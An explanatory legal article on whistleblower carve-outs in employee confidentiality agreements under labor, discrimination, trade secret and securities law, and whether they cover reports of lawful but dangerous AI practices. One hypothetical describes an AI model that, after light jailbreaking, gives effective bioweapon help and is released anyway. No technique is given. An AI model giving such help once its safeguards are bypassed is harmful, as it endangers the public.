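# Protected-activity carve-outs in employee confidentiality agreements, and whether they cover lawful but dangerous AI practices

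## What a confidentiality agreement restricts and what a carve-out does

A confidentiality agreement is any contract term that forbids a worker from disclosing an employer's information. A carve-out is wording that exempts specified disclosures from that ban, so that the worker may still, for example, report suspected fraud to a government agency. Labor lawyers call the same wording a savings clause.

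Secrecy terms are common across many industries, according to GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a review by the federal audit office for members of Congress. Employers want them partly because a design or a customer list may lose its value once a competitor has it. But agencies that enforce the law depend on insiders to learn what companies are doing. Lawmakers have therefore shielded workers who file a charge, report a suspected violation to an agency, or testify in an investigation, which lawyers call protected activity. They did this one subject at a time. Securities, labor, trade secret, government contracting and state laws each set their own requirements for confidentiality agreements, and the carve-out in a modern contract is largely a collection of terms added to meet them.

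A worker may encounter secrecy terms several times in one job. Mary Cafasso, the chief scientist of a General Dynamics subsidiary in Arizona, signed a confidentiality agreement when the company hired her in 2001. When it eliminated her position in 2006, it gave her exit forms that repeated her nondisclosure duty, along with a severance agreement. Companies also put secrecy terms in lawsuit settlements and in the paperwork for a worker's shares, as OpenAI did with the exit documents that became public in 2024.

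### How a typical clause is built

Cafasso's agreement, much of which the judge quoted in *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems, et al* (US District Court for the District of Arizona, 2009), is a fairly typical example. It defined confidential information as all confidential information and trade secrets, labeled or not and in any form, that she learned or developed and that related to the business, products or research of the company or its suppliers and customers. While employed, she could disclose this information only as her work required. After she left, she could disclose it only to people the company had specifically authorized. The agreement also made every document the company's property and required her to return all copies when she left.

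Cafasso acknowledged in advance that any breach would do the company irreparable harm, which entitled it to an injunction (a court order to stop) without posting a bond. She also promised to pay the company's legal costs if it sued her and won.

Exceptions usually come last, and in the passages the judge quoted they cover only information already public and disclosures that Cafasso's duties called for. Neither exception helps a worker who wants to approach a regulator. The judge treated it as undisputed that Cafasso broke the agreement by giving confidential information to her own lawyers. A definition of this kind also does not distinguish information that a competitor would pay for from information that the public might need, since a circuit diagram and a test result showing that a product is dangerous both relate to the company's products.

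Some clauses go further. *Promises of Silence* (Garfield, 1998) reprints the terms on which the tobacco company Brown & Williamson settled a lawsuit against a former executive, Jeffrey Wigand. Wigand agreed that all information he had acquired through the job was confidential, whether or not it was a trade secret. He also accepted a nondisparagement clause, which bars criticism of the employer even when it relies on public information. In 1995 CBS canceled an interview with him because it feared liability for interfering with the agreement, and broadcast it only after other news organizations had published his accusations.

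A carve-out exempts specified disclosures from a confidentiality agreement without changing the agreement's definition of confidential information or the general duty to protect it. It protects a disclosure only if it covers both the recipient and the subject. For example, a carve-out for reporting securities violations to the securities regulator does not protect a letter to a newspaper, or a report to the same regulator about a chemical leak that has no bearing on investors.

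### Freedom to promise silence, and its uncertain limits

American contract law presumes that adults may sell their silence. Garfield surveyed the cases and found that courts routinely refused to enforce such promises only in a few narrow areas, such as agreements to conceal a crime or suppress a witness's testimony. Courts also struck down overbroad employee confidentiality agreements, but they did so because the agreements restrained trade, and they hardly considered the public's interest in hearing the information.

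Elsewhere a judge has to weigh the particular case. The usual test is section 178 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the case law. RVCC's *Legality*, a community college textbook chapter, reproduces the section. A term is unenforceable if legislation makes it so, or if a public policy against enforcement "clearly" outweighs the interest in enforcing it. In favor of enforcement, the judge considers the parties' justified expectations, any loss that refusal would cause, and any special public interest in enforcing the term. Against enforcement, the judge considers how strong the opposing policy is, based on legislation and earlier decisions, how likely refusal is to advance that policy, how serious any misconduct was, and how directly the misconduct was connected to the term. In a close case, the judge enforces the term.

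Under this test, a court can refuse to enforce a contract even if the conduct behind it is legal. In *Bovard v. American Horse Enterprises* (1988), which the same chapter excerpts, a California court refused to enforce promissory notes given as payment for a company that made marijuana paraphernalia. Making paraphernalia was lawful when the parties signed, but the court inferred a policy against it from the statutes that banned the drug itself. That reasoning could help a worker who knows of a lawful but dangerous practice, though only if there is a closely related statute.

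Courts have reached different results even where silence put people at risk. In 1988, an Ohio court held that a school district's promise to hide a teacher's pedophilia from the teacher's next district was void. A Connecticut court cited that decision in *Giannecchini v. Hospital of St. Raphael*, heard in 2000, but reached the opposite result. The hospital had promised to erase a nurse's dismissal from its files, then told a prospective employer about "several serious medication errors." The judge recognized that the matter was potentially one of life and death for patients, but found the disclosure a clear breach. The state's statutes on personnel files had no exception for the safety of third parties, and the judge thought adding one was up to the legislature. In both cases the employer had made the promise, but a worker's promise raises the same difficulty because the people at risk have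 no part in the agreement.

Courts tend to give more protection to reports to regulators. In 2000, a California appellate court refused to enforce a clause barring an investor from telling regulators about a selling agent's misconduct, as Baker described in *Court Strikes Confidentiality Provision in Customer Settlement Agreement*. Courts can also refuse to enforce a clause because it is too broad. In 2021, a federal court in New York found the Trump campaign's nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms too vague and overbroad to enforce, according to the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group.

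None of this gives a worker much to rely on beforehand. Cafasso asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to recognize a public-policy exception for people who expose fraud on the government. The judges saw "some merit" in the idea but didn't decide whether to adopt it, because no exception would have covered her copying of tens of thousands of documents. She already faced a $300,000 award of legal fees, which she said would probably bankrupt her. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems, et al* (2011), the US District Court for the District of Arizona added $64,849.50 for the appeal.

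Few workers will take that risk to find out what the law is. Most of the specialists GAO interviewed said that unclear or overly restrictive agreements discourage disclosures. They explained that even an unenforceable clause can have this chilling effect, because the people who signed it do not know that a court would not enforce it. This gives an employer a reason to keep a doubtful clause in its forms, since the clause may deter disclosures even if no judge ever reviews it. Wilf-Townsend (2025) argued for penalizing companies that put clearly unenforceable terms into mass contracts, reasoning that the drafter is much better placed than the signer to know what a court will uphold.

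### Four ways a statute can intervene

Legislatures and agencies have used four techniques to make the outcome less of a gamble.

A statute can declare the clause void. Under the whistleblower provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive the provision's protections. A milder version makes a term voidable, meaning that the protected party may escape it. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's handbook for employers, lists California rules of this kind for settlement terms that hide the facts of certain sexual harassment claims. Voiding a clause stops a court from enforcing it but does not penalize the employer for including it.

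The second technique is to forbid the employer from using the clause at all. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does this, and the SEC can penalize a company for the wording of an agreement.

A gentler method is to withhold some remedies from an employer that leaves out a required notice. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 requires employers to include an immunity notice, which states certain whistleblower protections, in their confidentiality agreements. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, an employer that omits the notice can still sue the worker for trade secret theft but cannot recover exemplary damages (extra damages meant to punish) or attorney fees under that act.

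Finally, the law can prescribe the carve-out's wording. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, comes close to this when it handles retaliation complaints. GAO reported that OSHA's manual contains a template under which nothing in a settlement limits the worker's right to give information to the government. The parties may draft their own version, but OSHA will not close the case if the settlement restricts such reports. Some state laws passed since 2018 spell out the required sentence.

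Small differences in wording determine how far any of these reaches. Some state whistleblower laws forbid employers from adopting a "rule, regulation, or policy" against reporting but do not mention contracts. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned in its guide *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that such language probably does not cover an individual agreement that does not stem from a broader company policy.

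### Three separate liabilities

Calling a disclosure "protected" can mean that the employer may not fire or otherwise punish the worker for it, that the employer may not sue for breach of the confidentiality agreement, or that the employer may not sue for misappropriation of trade secrets. These are separate legal questions, and a law can settle one without settling the other two.

Cafasso's case raised all three. She believed that her employer was cheating the government of patent rights, and she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud on the government. She also claimed retaliation, but lost because the judge found that no reasonable employee could have thought her suspicions might lead to a case under that act, and that the executive who cut her department didn't know about them. The company countersued for breach of contract and trade secret misappropriation,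 among other things. It won the contract claim and then dropped the rest. On the contract claim, the US District Court for the District of Arizona said that a rule against punishing employees who lawfully report fraud does not allow them to break a contract while looking for evidence.

In 2015, Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank, sent the bank's federal regulator a document about suspected wrongdoing, and the bank dismissed him that June. He sued for retaliation, and the bank countersued, alleging among other things that he had broken his confidentiality agreement. According to JD Supra, a legal publishing site, the judge in 2017 weighed public policy separately for Erhart's disclosures to the government, to the press, to family members and in the court complaint, and for his copying of bank documents. The agreement could not bar his communications with the SEC. A jury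 eventually awarded him $1.5 million, a third of it for defamation, and rejected all six of the bank's claims. In *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2023), the US District Court for the Southern District of California let the verdict stand, almost eight years after the suit began.

The statutes have the same gaps. California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, mainly prohibits retaliation. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act extends to liability under "any Federal or State trade secret law," a phrase that does not mention contracts. Voiding a secrecy clause does not stop an employer from dismissing the person who ignored it. A former employee no longer has that job to lose, but the promise of silence and the duty to protect trade secrets usually outlast the employment.

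### Danger without a violation

Most of these protections also require the worker to be reporting a violation of law. A lawful but dangerous practice creates a serious risk to the public without breaking any current law or rule. In an example from LawAI, internal tests show that an AI model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its safeguards), can provide extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government.

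If the release breaks no law, section 1102.5 does not protect the employee from dismissal, because it covers reports of violations. The trade secret immunity does not apply either, because it covers disclosures made "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law." Against a contract claim, the employee could use the reasoning of *Bovard* and point to the statutes against biological weapons, but a judge would assess that argument only after the disclosure, when the employee could no longer take it back.

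Erhart had to show only that he reasonably believed the bank had broken the law, so an employee who is reasonably mistaken about the law can still win. As a result, an employee who correctly concludes that a dangerous release is legal has a weaker claim than a colleague who reasonably but mistakenly believes it is illegal.

Some statutes protect reports of serious danger whether or not anyone has broken a law, including California's SB 53, which covers certain employees of frontier AI developers. But employers write their carve-outs mainly to satisfy older laws, which protect reports of violations. The question is whether a carve-out that meets all of those requirements would also cover the employee who ran the tests.

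## Labor and discrimination law: the right to file charges and discuss working conditions

The oldest limits on confidentiality agreements come from the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces. Section 7 of the act gives employees the right to form and join unions, bargain collectively, and engage in other "concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection." Section 8(a)(1) forbids employers to interfere with those rights. Neither section mentions confidentiality agreements, but the Board treats an agreement as interference if it can stop workers from comparing their pay or telling a union organizer about conditions in a plant.

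### Which workers and which subjects

Workers have these rights whether or not they have a union. According to Constangy's *No-disparagement, confidentiality provisions in separation agreements violate Section 7, NLRB says*, the Board's leading decision on severance terms applies to all employees under the act, which generally means anyone who is not a supervisor. Employees include professionals such as engineers and doctors, as well as former employees, who usually remain bound by their confidentiality agreements.

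Congress removed supervisors from the act in 1947, soon after the Supreme Court allowed foremen at the carmaker Packard to unionize. Congress decided that employers were entitled to the loyalty of the people who direct their workforce. A supervisor, whatever their title, is someone who uses independent judgment to hire, discipline, assign or direct other workers, or whose recommendations on these matters carry real weight. In 1974 the Court read the act to also exclude managers who set company policy. At an AI company, a research engineer would normally have Section 7 rights, but the head of a team might not. An executive who decides whether a model is safe enough to release almost certainly would not, so some of the people who know most about a company's risks have no protection under this law.

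Section 7 covers what employees do together, or on each other's behalf, to improve their situation as employees, including their pay, hours, staffing, discipline and safety at work. An engineer who complains only about her own bonus is usually unprotected because she is acting alone, but trying to get colleagues to join her can count as concerted activity.

### What a carve-out has to preserve

To comply with the National Labor Relations Act, a confidentiality agreement must leave workers free to file charges with the National Labor Relations Board, help it investigate, and discuss pay and working conditions with colleagues, unions and outsiders. Most carve-outs mention the right to file charges. Drafters more often make mistakes about voluntary help with investigations and discussion of pay and working conditions.

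In *Clark Distribution Systems* (2001), a worker promised in the "Confidentiality" paragraph of a severance agreement not to "voluntarily appear as a witness" or voluntarily supply documents for claims against the company. The Board found the promise unlawful. An exception for testimony under subpoena does not make such a term lawful, because investigators often depend on people who come forward without being asked. Former employees are especially useful to investigators because current staff may fear for their jobs.

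Vague exceptions have also failed to save confidentiality clauses. In July 2023 Valley Radiology, a medical practice in North Carolina, offered to let a departing radiologist, Leena Mammen, keep $25,000 of her signing bonus if she signed a separation agreement. The agreement prohibited her from disclosing its existence or contents except to a short list of people, by court order, or "as otherwise allowed under applicable law." Read literally, the last exception covers everything Section 7 protects. The administrative law judge still found the clause unlawful and did not discuss that exception (Giannasi, 2026, *Valley Radiology, P.A.*).

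The Board explained its general objection to this kind of drafting in *Ingram Book* (1994), remarking that rank-and-file employees do not carry lawbooks to work. An employee who does not already know that labor law protects a conversation about severance pay will not learn it from an exception for whatever the law allows. The clause therefore has the same chilling effect with or without the exception.

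### The tests for work rules and severance terms

*Stericycle* (2023) sets the test for standing policies, such as a secrecy rule in a staff handbook. The Board's General Counsel, who acts as its prosecutor, must show that the rule has a reasonable tendency to discourage employees from using their rights. The Board reads the rule from the perspective of an employee who depends on the job economically and is thinking of engaging in protected activity, according to Mondaq's *Relief May Soon Be On The Way For Employers Before The NLRB*. If the General Counsel succeeds, the rule is presumed unlawful unless the employer proves that it serves a legitimate and substantial business interest that a narrower rule could not serve. Under the earlier *Boeing* test (2017), the Board weighed a rule's effect on workers against the employer's reasons, with no presumption either way, as Mondaq's *NLRB General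 Counsel Issues Memorandum Asking Board To Overturn Biden-Era Precedent* explained. The difference matters for a definition like the one Mary Cafasso signed at General Dynamics, which covered everything related to the company's business. An employee could easily read such a definition to include salaries and staffing, and under *Stericycle* the employer would have to show why it needed one that broad.

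The test for severance terms comes from *McLaren Macomb*, also decided in 2023. A hospital had permanently furloughed 11 employees and offered them money to sign agreements that kept the terms secret and barred statements that could "disparage or harm the image of" the hospital. The Board held that merely offering such an agreement is unlawful unless any surrender of Section 7 rights is narrowly tailored, even if the worker never signs and the employer does nothing else wrong. It reasoned that accusing the hospital of breaking labor law would harm its image, so the nondisparagement clause, which had no end date, would bar the accusation. The secrecy clause would keep a worker from showing the agreement to the Board's investigators or to colleagues deciding whether to accept the same terms. Under two 2020 decisions, *Baylor* and *IGT*, such offers had been lawful if the agreement was voluntary,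 concerned only the period after employment, and came without other coercion.

In a March 2023 memo, then General Counsel Jennifer Abruzzo wrote that after *McLaren Macomb* an employer might still protect trade secrets for a limited time where it had a legitimate business need, and might bar maliciously untrue statements. Her acting successor withdrew the memo in February 2025, as Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* recounted. The withdrawal left *McLaren Macomb* in force because General Counsel memos do not bind the Board.

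### The rulings of 2026

The Board could not issue decisions for most of 2025 because it lacked a quorum after President Trump removed one of its members. It regained a quorum on January 7, 2026, with two Republicans, James Murphy and Scott Mayer, and one Democrat, David Prouty.

In its first ruling on secrecy that year, the NLRB upheld a confidentiality policy in Pfizer's arbitration agreement (*Pfizer*, March 4). According to the Board's weekly case summary (NLRB, 2026), the Federal Arbitration Act, which requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements, shielded the policy because its scope was suitably limited. Prouty agreed only because a 2020 precedent, *California Commerce Club*, required that result. He thought the precedent gave too little weight to employees' rights.

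On April 7, 2026, the Board ruled the other way on severance terms. All three members found that Prime Communications had broken the law by issuing and maintaining severance agreements with "overly broad nondisparagement and confidentiality provisions," according to the NLRB's weekly summary. But Murphy and Mayer said they were applying *McLaren Macomb* only as existing precedent and would be open to reconsidering it. By custom, the Board overrules precedent only with three votes, one more than they had.

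A month later, an administrative law judge applied the same precedent to the chemical company Detrex's agreement with a former employee. The agreement prohibited the employee from revealing "confidential and proprietary information" at "any time" but did not define confidential information, and its nondisparagement clause had no time limit. Venable reported that the judge found both terms unlawful because neither was narrowly tailored. Many agreements contain a confidentiality term much like Detrex's, so the ruling is at least as relevant to ordinary drafting as the Board's own decisions.

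The most useful ruling on carve-outs came on August 10, 2026, when the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) considered Ralphs Grocery's mandatory arbitration policy. The policy sent workplace disputes to a private arbitrator but included a savings clause that preserved access to the Board. Board members Murphy and Mayer held that the clause was specific enough to resolve any ambiguity in the policy's general language, so a reasonable employee would not think the policy barred them from filing charges. According to the NLRB's August 2026 summary, member Prouty dissented because he found the clause neither prominent nor clear, and thought it left employees with the impression that filing a charge was futile because every dispute had to end in arbitration.

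The same clause did not save all of the policy, which barred employees from disclosing the existence, content or outcome of an arbitration. The majority relied on *California Commerce Club* to allow secrecy about content and outcome, but all three members struck down the ban on revealing that an arbitration existed. The majority thought that ban could permanently limit discussion of workplace conditions, according to HR Law Watch's *NLRB Composition Shifts With Macy's Arrival*. Ralphs's savings clause named the Board, while Valley Radiology's referred only to "applicable law," which probably explains much of the difference in outcome. The cases also arose under different precedents, since a 2020 decision, *Anderson Enterprises*, expressly allows a clear savings clause to cure an arbitration agreement that would otherwise restrict access to agencies. Ralphs's success is therefore weaker evidence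 about what would save an ordinary confidentiality agreement.

In October, the Board dismissed a challenge to an employer's policy that restricted staff from forwarding work emails and documents to personal accounts and from sharing company information with outsiders. The later version of the policy excluded wages, benefits and working conditions from the definition of confidential business information, so employees did not have to find an exception at the end. National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for October 2026* (2026) reported that the Board relied on a 2019 precedent on the use of company technology. The decision therefore does not establish that the wording would pass *Stericycle*, but it does show that an employee may have no right to send herself documents about a subject she has a protected right to discuss.

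### The request to overrule *McLaren Macomb*

A third Republican, James Macy, joined the Board on August 17, 2026. Nine days later, in the memo *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026), the new General Counsel, Crystal Carey, listed the precedents she wanted the Board to revisit. She confirmed that she was asking it to overrule *McLaren Macomb* in the Valley Radiology case and *Stericycle* in a case against Honeywell. She told regional offices to keep prosecuting under existing law in the meantime.

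Laura Bandini, a lawyer in her office, set out its reasoning in *Counsel for the General Counsel's Answering Brief to the Respondent's Exceptions*. Bandini proposed that a severance term should be unlawful only if it explicitly waives Section 7 rights and the waiver is not narrowly tailored. She argued that the Board had been treating any clause that could conceivably touch protected activity as such a waiver. In her view, this effectively required employers to write labor law into ordinary terms and endangered agreements that departing workers rely on for money. She also argued that former employees have less at stake in a company's working conditions because they no longer benefit from improvements.

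The Board had rejected much of this in 2023. It pointed out that when a worker gives up her rights, her colleagues lose her support and the Board loses a witness. It quoted an older decision that "the rights of the public may not be traded away" in such a bargain. The Board's argument seems stronger where silence keeps information from an agency, and Bandini largely conceded that point. Her test would still outlaw explicit promises not to help other employees before the Board or not to file charges over future events. She asked the Board to find Valley Radiology's nondisparagement clause unlawful even under the new test, because it effectively barred voluntary assistance, but to uphold the clause that kept the agreement's terms secret. She added that an employer should not be able to use even a lawful clause to sue a former employee for giving the Board testimony.

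The dispute is therefore mainly about general criticism of the employer and discussion of severance terms. An employer that expressly preserves workers' rights to file charges and voluntarily help investigators would meet that part of either test. But if Bandini's test prevails, employers could return to standard forms with a broad nondisparagement clause that doesn't mention protected activity, and workers would again have to guess whether it bars them from complaining to the press about their hours.

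The Board does not appear to have decided *Valley Radiology* by early December 2026. Neither the National Law Review roundup published on November 30 nor the one for September lists a ruling. *McLaren Macomb* therefore seems to remain the law, though three sitting members could overrule it. The new majority has begun to change other precedents. In September it restored an employer-friendly standard for disciplining workers who misbehave during protected activity. National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for September 2026* (2026) called this the first significant shift since Carey's memo.

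An employer that loses under the present rule pays little, because the act provides no fines. Giannasi ordered Valley Radiology to offer Mammen an agreement without the two clauses and to post a notice for 60 days stating that employees may organize and act together for their benefit and protection. He refused to make the company forgive the $25,000 loan, because only the clauses violated the act. A worker also has only six months to file a charge. An employer may therefore reasonably decide to keep a doubtful clause until someone complains.

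### Discrimination charges and the waiver of recovery

Discrimination law has a similar rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the federal laws against job discrimination, and a worker usually begins a case by filing a charge with it. A departing worker may release her existing discrimination claims in exchange for severance pay, but she cannot validly promise not to file a charge or give the EEOC information.

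Under the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990, a waiver of age discrimination claims cannot affect the Commission's power to enforce the law, and an employer cannot use one to justify interfering with a worker's right to file a charge or take part in an investigation. The Commission's regulation on these waivers also prohibits terms that penalize filing or set preconditions for it. Among other things, the act requires a waiver to refer specifically to age claims, exclude claims that arise after the worker signs, and advise the worker in writing to consult a lawyer. The worker must have at least 21 days to consider the waiver, or 45 in a group layoff, and seven days after signing to revoke it.

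Courts had adopted the basic rule before Congress acted. In *EEOC v. Cosmair* (1987), a company stopped paying severance to a former employee after he filed an age discrimination charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. A federal appeals court held that a promise not to file a charge would be void as against public policy, but that he could give up the right to recover money, whether in his own lawsuit or in one the Commission brought for him. In 1997 the Commission issued guidance applying the same distinction to all the discrimination laws it then enforced. It reasoned that a private agreement can settle what an employer owes one person but cannot keep the government from learning about practices that may harm others.

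Many carve-outs reflect this compromise by stating that nothing in the agreement prevents the worker from filing a charge or cooperating with the Commission, but that she gives up any individual relief that might result. This waiver is permissible for discrimination charges, but extending it to every government agency creates a problem because securities regulators do not allow workers to waive whistleblower awards.

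A worker who has waived the right to recover money remains free to help an investigation, but she has less reason to spend months doing so. The freedom to file covers unlawful discrimination, not every practice a worker thinks harmful. Some state laws passed since 2018 restrict secrecy about harassment and discrimination more broadly, including agreements that limit what workers may tell the public.

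### Hazards to staff and hazards to the public

Employees of AI companies can use these rights for some safety complaints. Staff who review violent model outputs all day could jointly complain about the strain. Engineers could tell a reporter that management punishes people who raise problems, or that a release schedule requires 80-hour weeks. Departing staff could compare the secrecy terms attached to their severance. All of these concern how the company treats its employees, but model details might still be trade secrets that employees have no right to publish.

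Section 7 usually does not protect complaints about a danger that a product poses to other people. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), technicians at a television station handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programs without mentioning their contract dispute with the company. The Supreme Court upheld their firing. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the Board found that two nurses were not protected when they called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they had acted out of concern for the residents and not over their own working conditions. On April 9, 2026, in *Korean Resource Center*, the Board upheld the dismissal of a union's claim that the organization had unlawfully fired an employee for emailing a third party to complain that a planned mural was racially offensive. The Board noted that the email had grown out of earlier group activity but was not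 for mutual aid or protection.

The best argument for wider coverage starts from *Eastex* (1978), in which the Supreme Court held that employees may seek to improve their situation through channels outside the workplace, including political appeals. AI safety staff could argue that a dangerous release affects them as employees because they may have to sign test results they do not trust, take the blame after an accident, or work with too few people. The Board has protected nurses who said publicly that short staffing endangered patients, because staffing is also one of the nurses' own working conditions. On this view, a complaint that the company allowed four days for tests that needed three weeks is about both workload and public safety.

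But the Court also recognized in *Eastex* that the link between an employee's speech and employees' interests can be too weak for the speech to be protected. Almost any objection to a product can be redescribed as discomfort about having to work on it, and if that were enough, "mutual aid or protection" would have hardly any limit. The argument against protection is stronger when the worker says only that the product is dangerous. In LawAI's biological-weapon example, the employee's report to the government concerns neither pay nor conditions, the employee may be acting alone, and the recipient is not an agency investigating a labor or discrimination charge. An agreement whose carve-out satisfies both the Board and the EEOC would still prohibit that disclosure.

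The employee may still be able to challenge the agreement itself. Under *McLaren Macomb* and *Stericycle*, the Board considers what a clause would discourage employees in general from doing. It can therefore find an overbroad clause unlawful even if the person who brings the charge mainly wanted to warn the public. The employer could then comply by adding an exception for wages, working conditions and Board charges, and still keep the test results secret.

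## Securities law since 2011: reports to the regulator and whistleblower awards

An employer that loses before the labor board usually has to rewrite a clause and post a notice. Under securities law, the employer can also be fined, and the worker may receive an award. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in July 2010, directs the SEC, the securities regulator, to pay people whose reports help it win cases. The SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede those reports, took effect in August 2011. The SEC has since applied the rule to many kinds of agreement. Its orders quote the clauses at issue, so they show how a carve-out can fail.

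### The award program and the words of the rule

To earn an award, a person must voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. The award is 10 to 30 percent of the money the government collects. In April 2026 the SEC awarded more than $50 million to one whistleblower in a case involving a company that had misled investors about the success of one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). The Senate committee that reported on the program in 2010 called the guaranteed 10 percent minimum critical, because an insider would look to it in "determining whether to take the enormous risk of blowing the whistle."

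Under Rule 21F-17(a), "no person" may take "any action to impede an individual" from contacting the SEC's staff directly about a possible violation of securities law. The rule's examples are enforcing a confidentiality agreement and threatening to enforce one. "No person" covers more than employers and listed companies, and "an individual" need not be an employee. The violation need only be "possible," so the rule also covers a worker whose suspicion turns out to be wrong. But it covers only communication with the SEC's staff, not with Congress, a newspaper or a safety regulator.

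The rule's full text, quoted in JD Supra's *Still More On Whether The SEC Exceeded Its Authority*, also exempts agreements about certain information related to the legal representation of a client. The rule therefore gives a company's lawyers less freedom than its engineers.

The most disputed word is "action." The SEC considers having someone sign a restrictive clause an action to impede, so it can find a violation without showing that the company enforced the clause or that anyone kept silent because of it. In most of the orders described below, the SEC stated that it knew of no instance of either.

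### KBR's pre-approval clause

KBR, an engineering firm in Houston, regularly investigated employees' complaints of misconduct, including possible securities violations. At the start of an interview, its investigators had witnesses sign a form that prohibited them from discussing the interview or its subject "without the prior authorization of the Law Department" and warned that they could lose their jobs if they did. The SEC found that this pre-approval clause violated the rule, and KBR paid $130,000. The order, *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015), was the agency's first against restrictive wording.

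KBR's form described the clause's purpose as protecting the integrity of the review, an ordinary concern because witnesses who compare notes can influence each other's accounts. KBR had also used the form since before the rule existed. The law firm WilmerHale objected in *SEC Applies Whistleblower Interference Rule to Corporate Confidentiality Requirement* that an "action to impede" must have the purpose of impeding. It argued that the SEC had found no such purpose and had instead penalized KBR for the effect of its wording.

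The rule's text gives this objection some support, since people rarely describe an accidental obstruction as an action to obstruct. But a company can almost always give an innocent reason for wanting secrecy, so a test of purpose would catch very few clauses. Harm would be even harder to prove, because the SEC would not have heard from a witness whom the form silenced. When it announced the case, the SEC (2015) relied instead on the "potential chilling effect" of a blanket ban. The drawback of that approach is that nobody knows how many reports KBR's form prevented, if any.

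KBR added a carve-out to the form, and the SEC printed the new wording in its order, so other companies could copy it. It lets employees report possible violations of "federal law or regulation" to any government agency, Congress or an inspector general without getting the Law Department's permission or telling the company. KBR also agreed to contact the US employees who had signed the old form.

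### Award waivers at BlueLinx and Health Net

Two orders in August 2016 dealt with agreements that let workers report to the regulator but made them give up any whistleblower award. The practice resembles a waiver permitted in discrimination cases, in which workers give up their right to recover money. Companies had extended that waiver to every agency.

BlueLinx, a building products distributor in Atlanta, had several severance forms, none of which let an employee volunteer information to the SEC. One form barred departing employees from disclosing anything about the business "unless compelled by law and after notice to BlueLinx." Others required the company's written consent unless the law compelled the disclosure. BlueLinx made the forms worse in mid-2013, nearly two years after the rule took effect. The new text allowed employees to file a charge with the SEC "if applicable law requires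 that Employee be permitted to do so," but required them to give up any money that might result.

About 160 people signed the revised forms. *In the Matter of BlueLinx Holdings Inc* (SEC, 2016) explained that the notice requirement forced employees to choose between identifying themselves to the company as whistleblowers and risking their severance pay. A notice requirement also takes away the anonymity that Dodd-Frank offers to people who report through a lawyer. The waiver was a separate violation because it removed the financial incentive that Congress had created. BlueLinx agreed to pay $265,000.

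Health Net, a California health insurer, revised its severance agreement in August 2011, just as the rule came into force. The new version required departing employees to waive the right to apply for an SEC whistleblower award, and cited the section of the law that created the awards. About 600 people signed it over the next two years. In June 2013 the company deleted the reference to SEC awards and added an assurance, in nearly the same words as the rule, that nothing in the agreement would "impede the employee from communicating directly with" any government regulator. But the company kept a general waiver of "any individual monetary recovery" from proceedings based on what an employee told the government, "to the maximum extent permitted by law."

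In *In the Matter of Health Net, Inc* (2016), the SEC found that both versions violated the rule and imposed a $340,000 penalty. A carve-out can therefore closely follow the rule's wording and still fail because another paragraph removes the award. Limiting the waiver to what the law permits did not help either, because an employee would have had to know that the law did not permit it. The labor board identified the same difficulty in *Ingram Book*.

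A company could argue that an award waiver leaves the worker free to call the SEC, and that she is only trading a remote chance of a large payment for a smaller, guaranteed one now. That argument is stronger than KBR's, because KBR's form did forbid the conversation. The SEC replies that Congress chose to get people to talk by paying them. In the SEC's *Company Punished for Severance Agreements That Removed Financial Incentives for Whistleblowing* (2016), Antonia Chion, an SEC enforcement official, called the awards "integral" to the program. The worker's interest also differs from the public's. A departing employee who knows of no fraud loses almost nothing by signing, but one who does know of a fraud may give up her incentive to report it for a few months' pay.

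### Investors, customers and private companies

The SEC sued Collector's Coffee, an online auction business for sports memorabilia, and its chief executive, Mykalai Kontilai, alleging that they had defrauded investors and impeded them from communicating with the agency. Kramer Levin's *SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Not Restricted to Employee Whistleblowers* describes the defendants' challenge to the rule's breadth. They argued that Congress had protected only employees who blow the whistle, so the SEC had exceeded its authority by writing a rule about any "person." A magistrate judge refused to dismiss the claim. In July 2021 the district court in New York agreed with the magistrate judge, because the statute defines a whistleblower as "any individual" who reports. It also rejected a First Amendment argument. That November, the court held that the agreements with investors, and the attempts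 to enforce them, violated the rule, according to Proskauer's *SDNY Confidentiality Agreement Impeded Investors from Whistleblowing*.

A commentator in the National Law Review disagreed with the ruling on the SEC's authority, and a single district court's decision does not bind other courts. The decision also does not settle WilmerHale's objection, because Collector's Coffee had tried to enforce its agreements. The law firm Troutman (2026) wrote that every SEC case of this kind had settled, so no court had decided whether the disputed wording in fact impedes anyone. *Collector's Coffee* is an exception to the claim that every case settled. But no company appears to have gone to court over a clause it never tried to use, perhaps because most of the penalties cost less than a lawsuit would.

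In September 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, paid a $225,000 penalty to the SEC for the same fault as Health Net's (SEC, 2023). The National Law Review reported that Monolith's separation agreements preserved the right to take part in government investigations, "but not the right to recover money damages" or other individual relief that an agency might award. The case matters for AI developers because many technology companies stay private for years while selling shares to investors and granting them to staff. The SEC's position is that their severance agreements must meet the same standard as a listed company's.

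Davis Polk's *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies* describes other cases that year over clauses that required former employees to tell the company if an agency contacted them, and clauses in which departing workers stated that they had not filed any complaint with the government. The second kind forces a worker who has already reported in secret either to sign a false statement or to refuse and give herself away.

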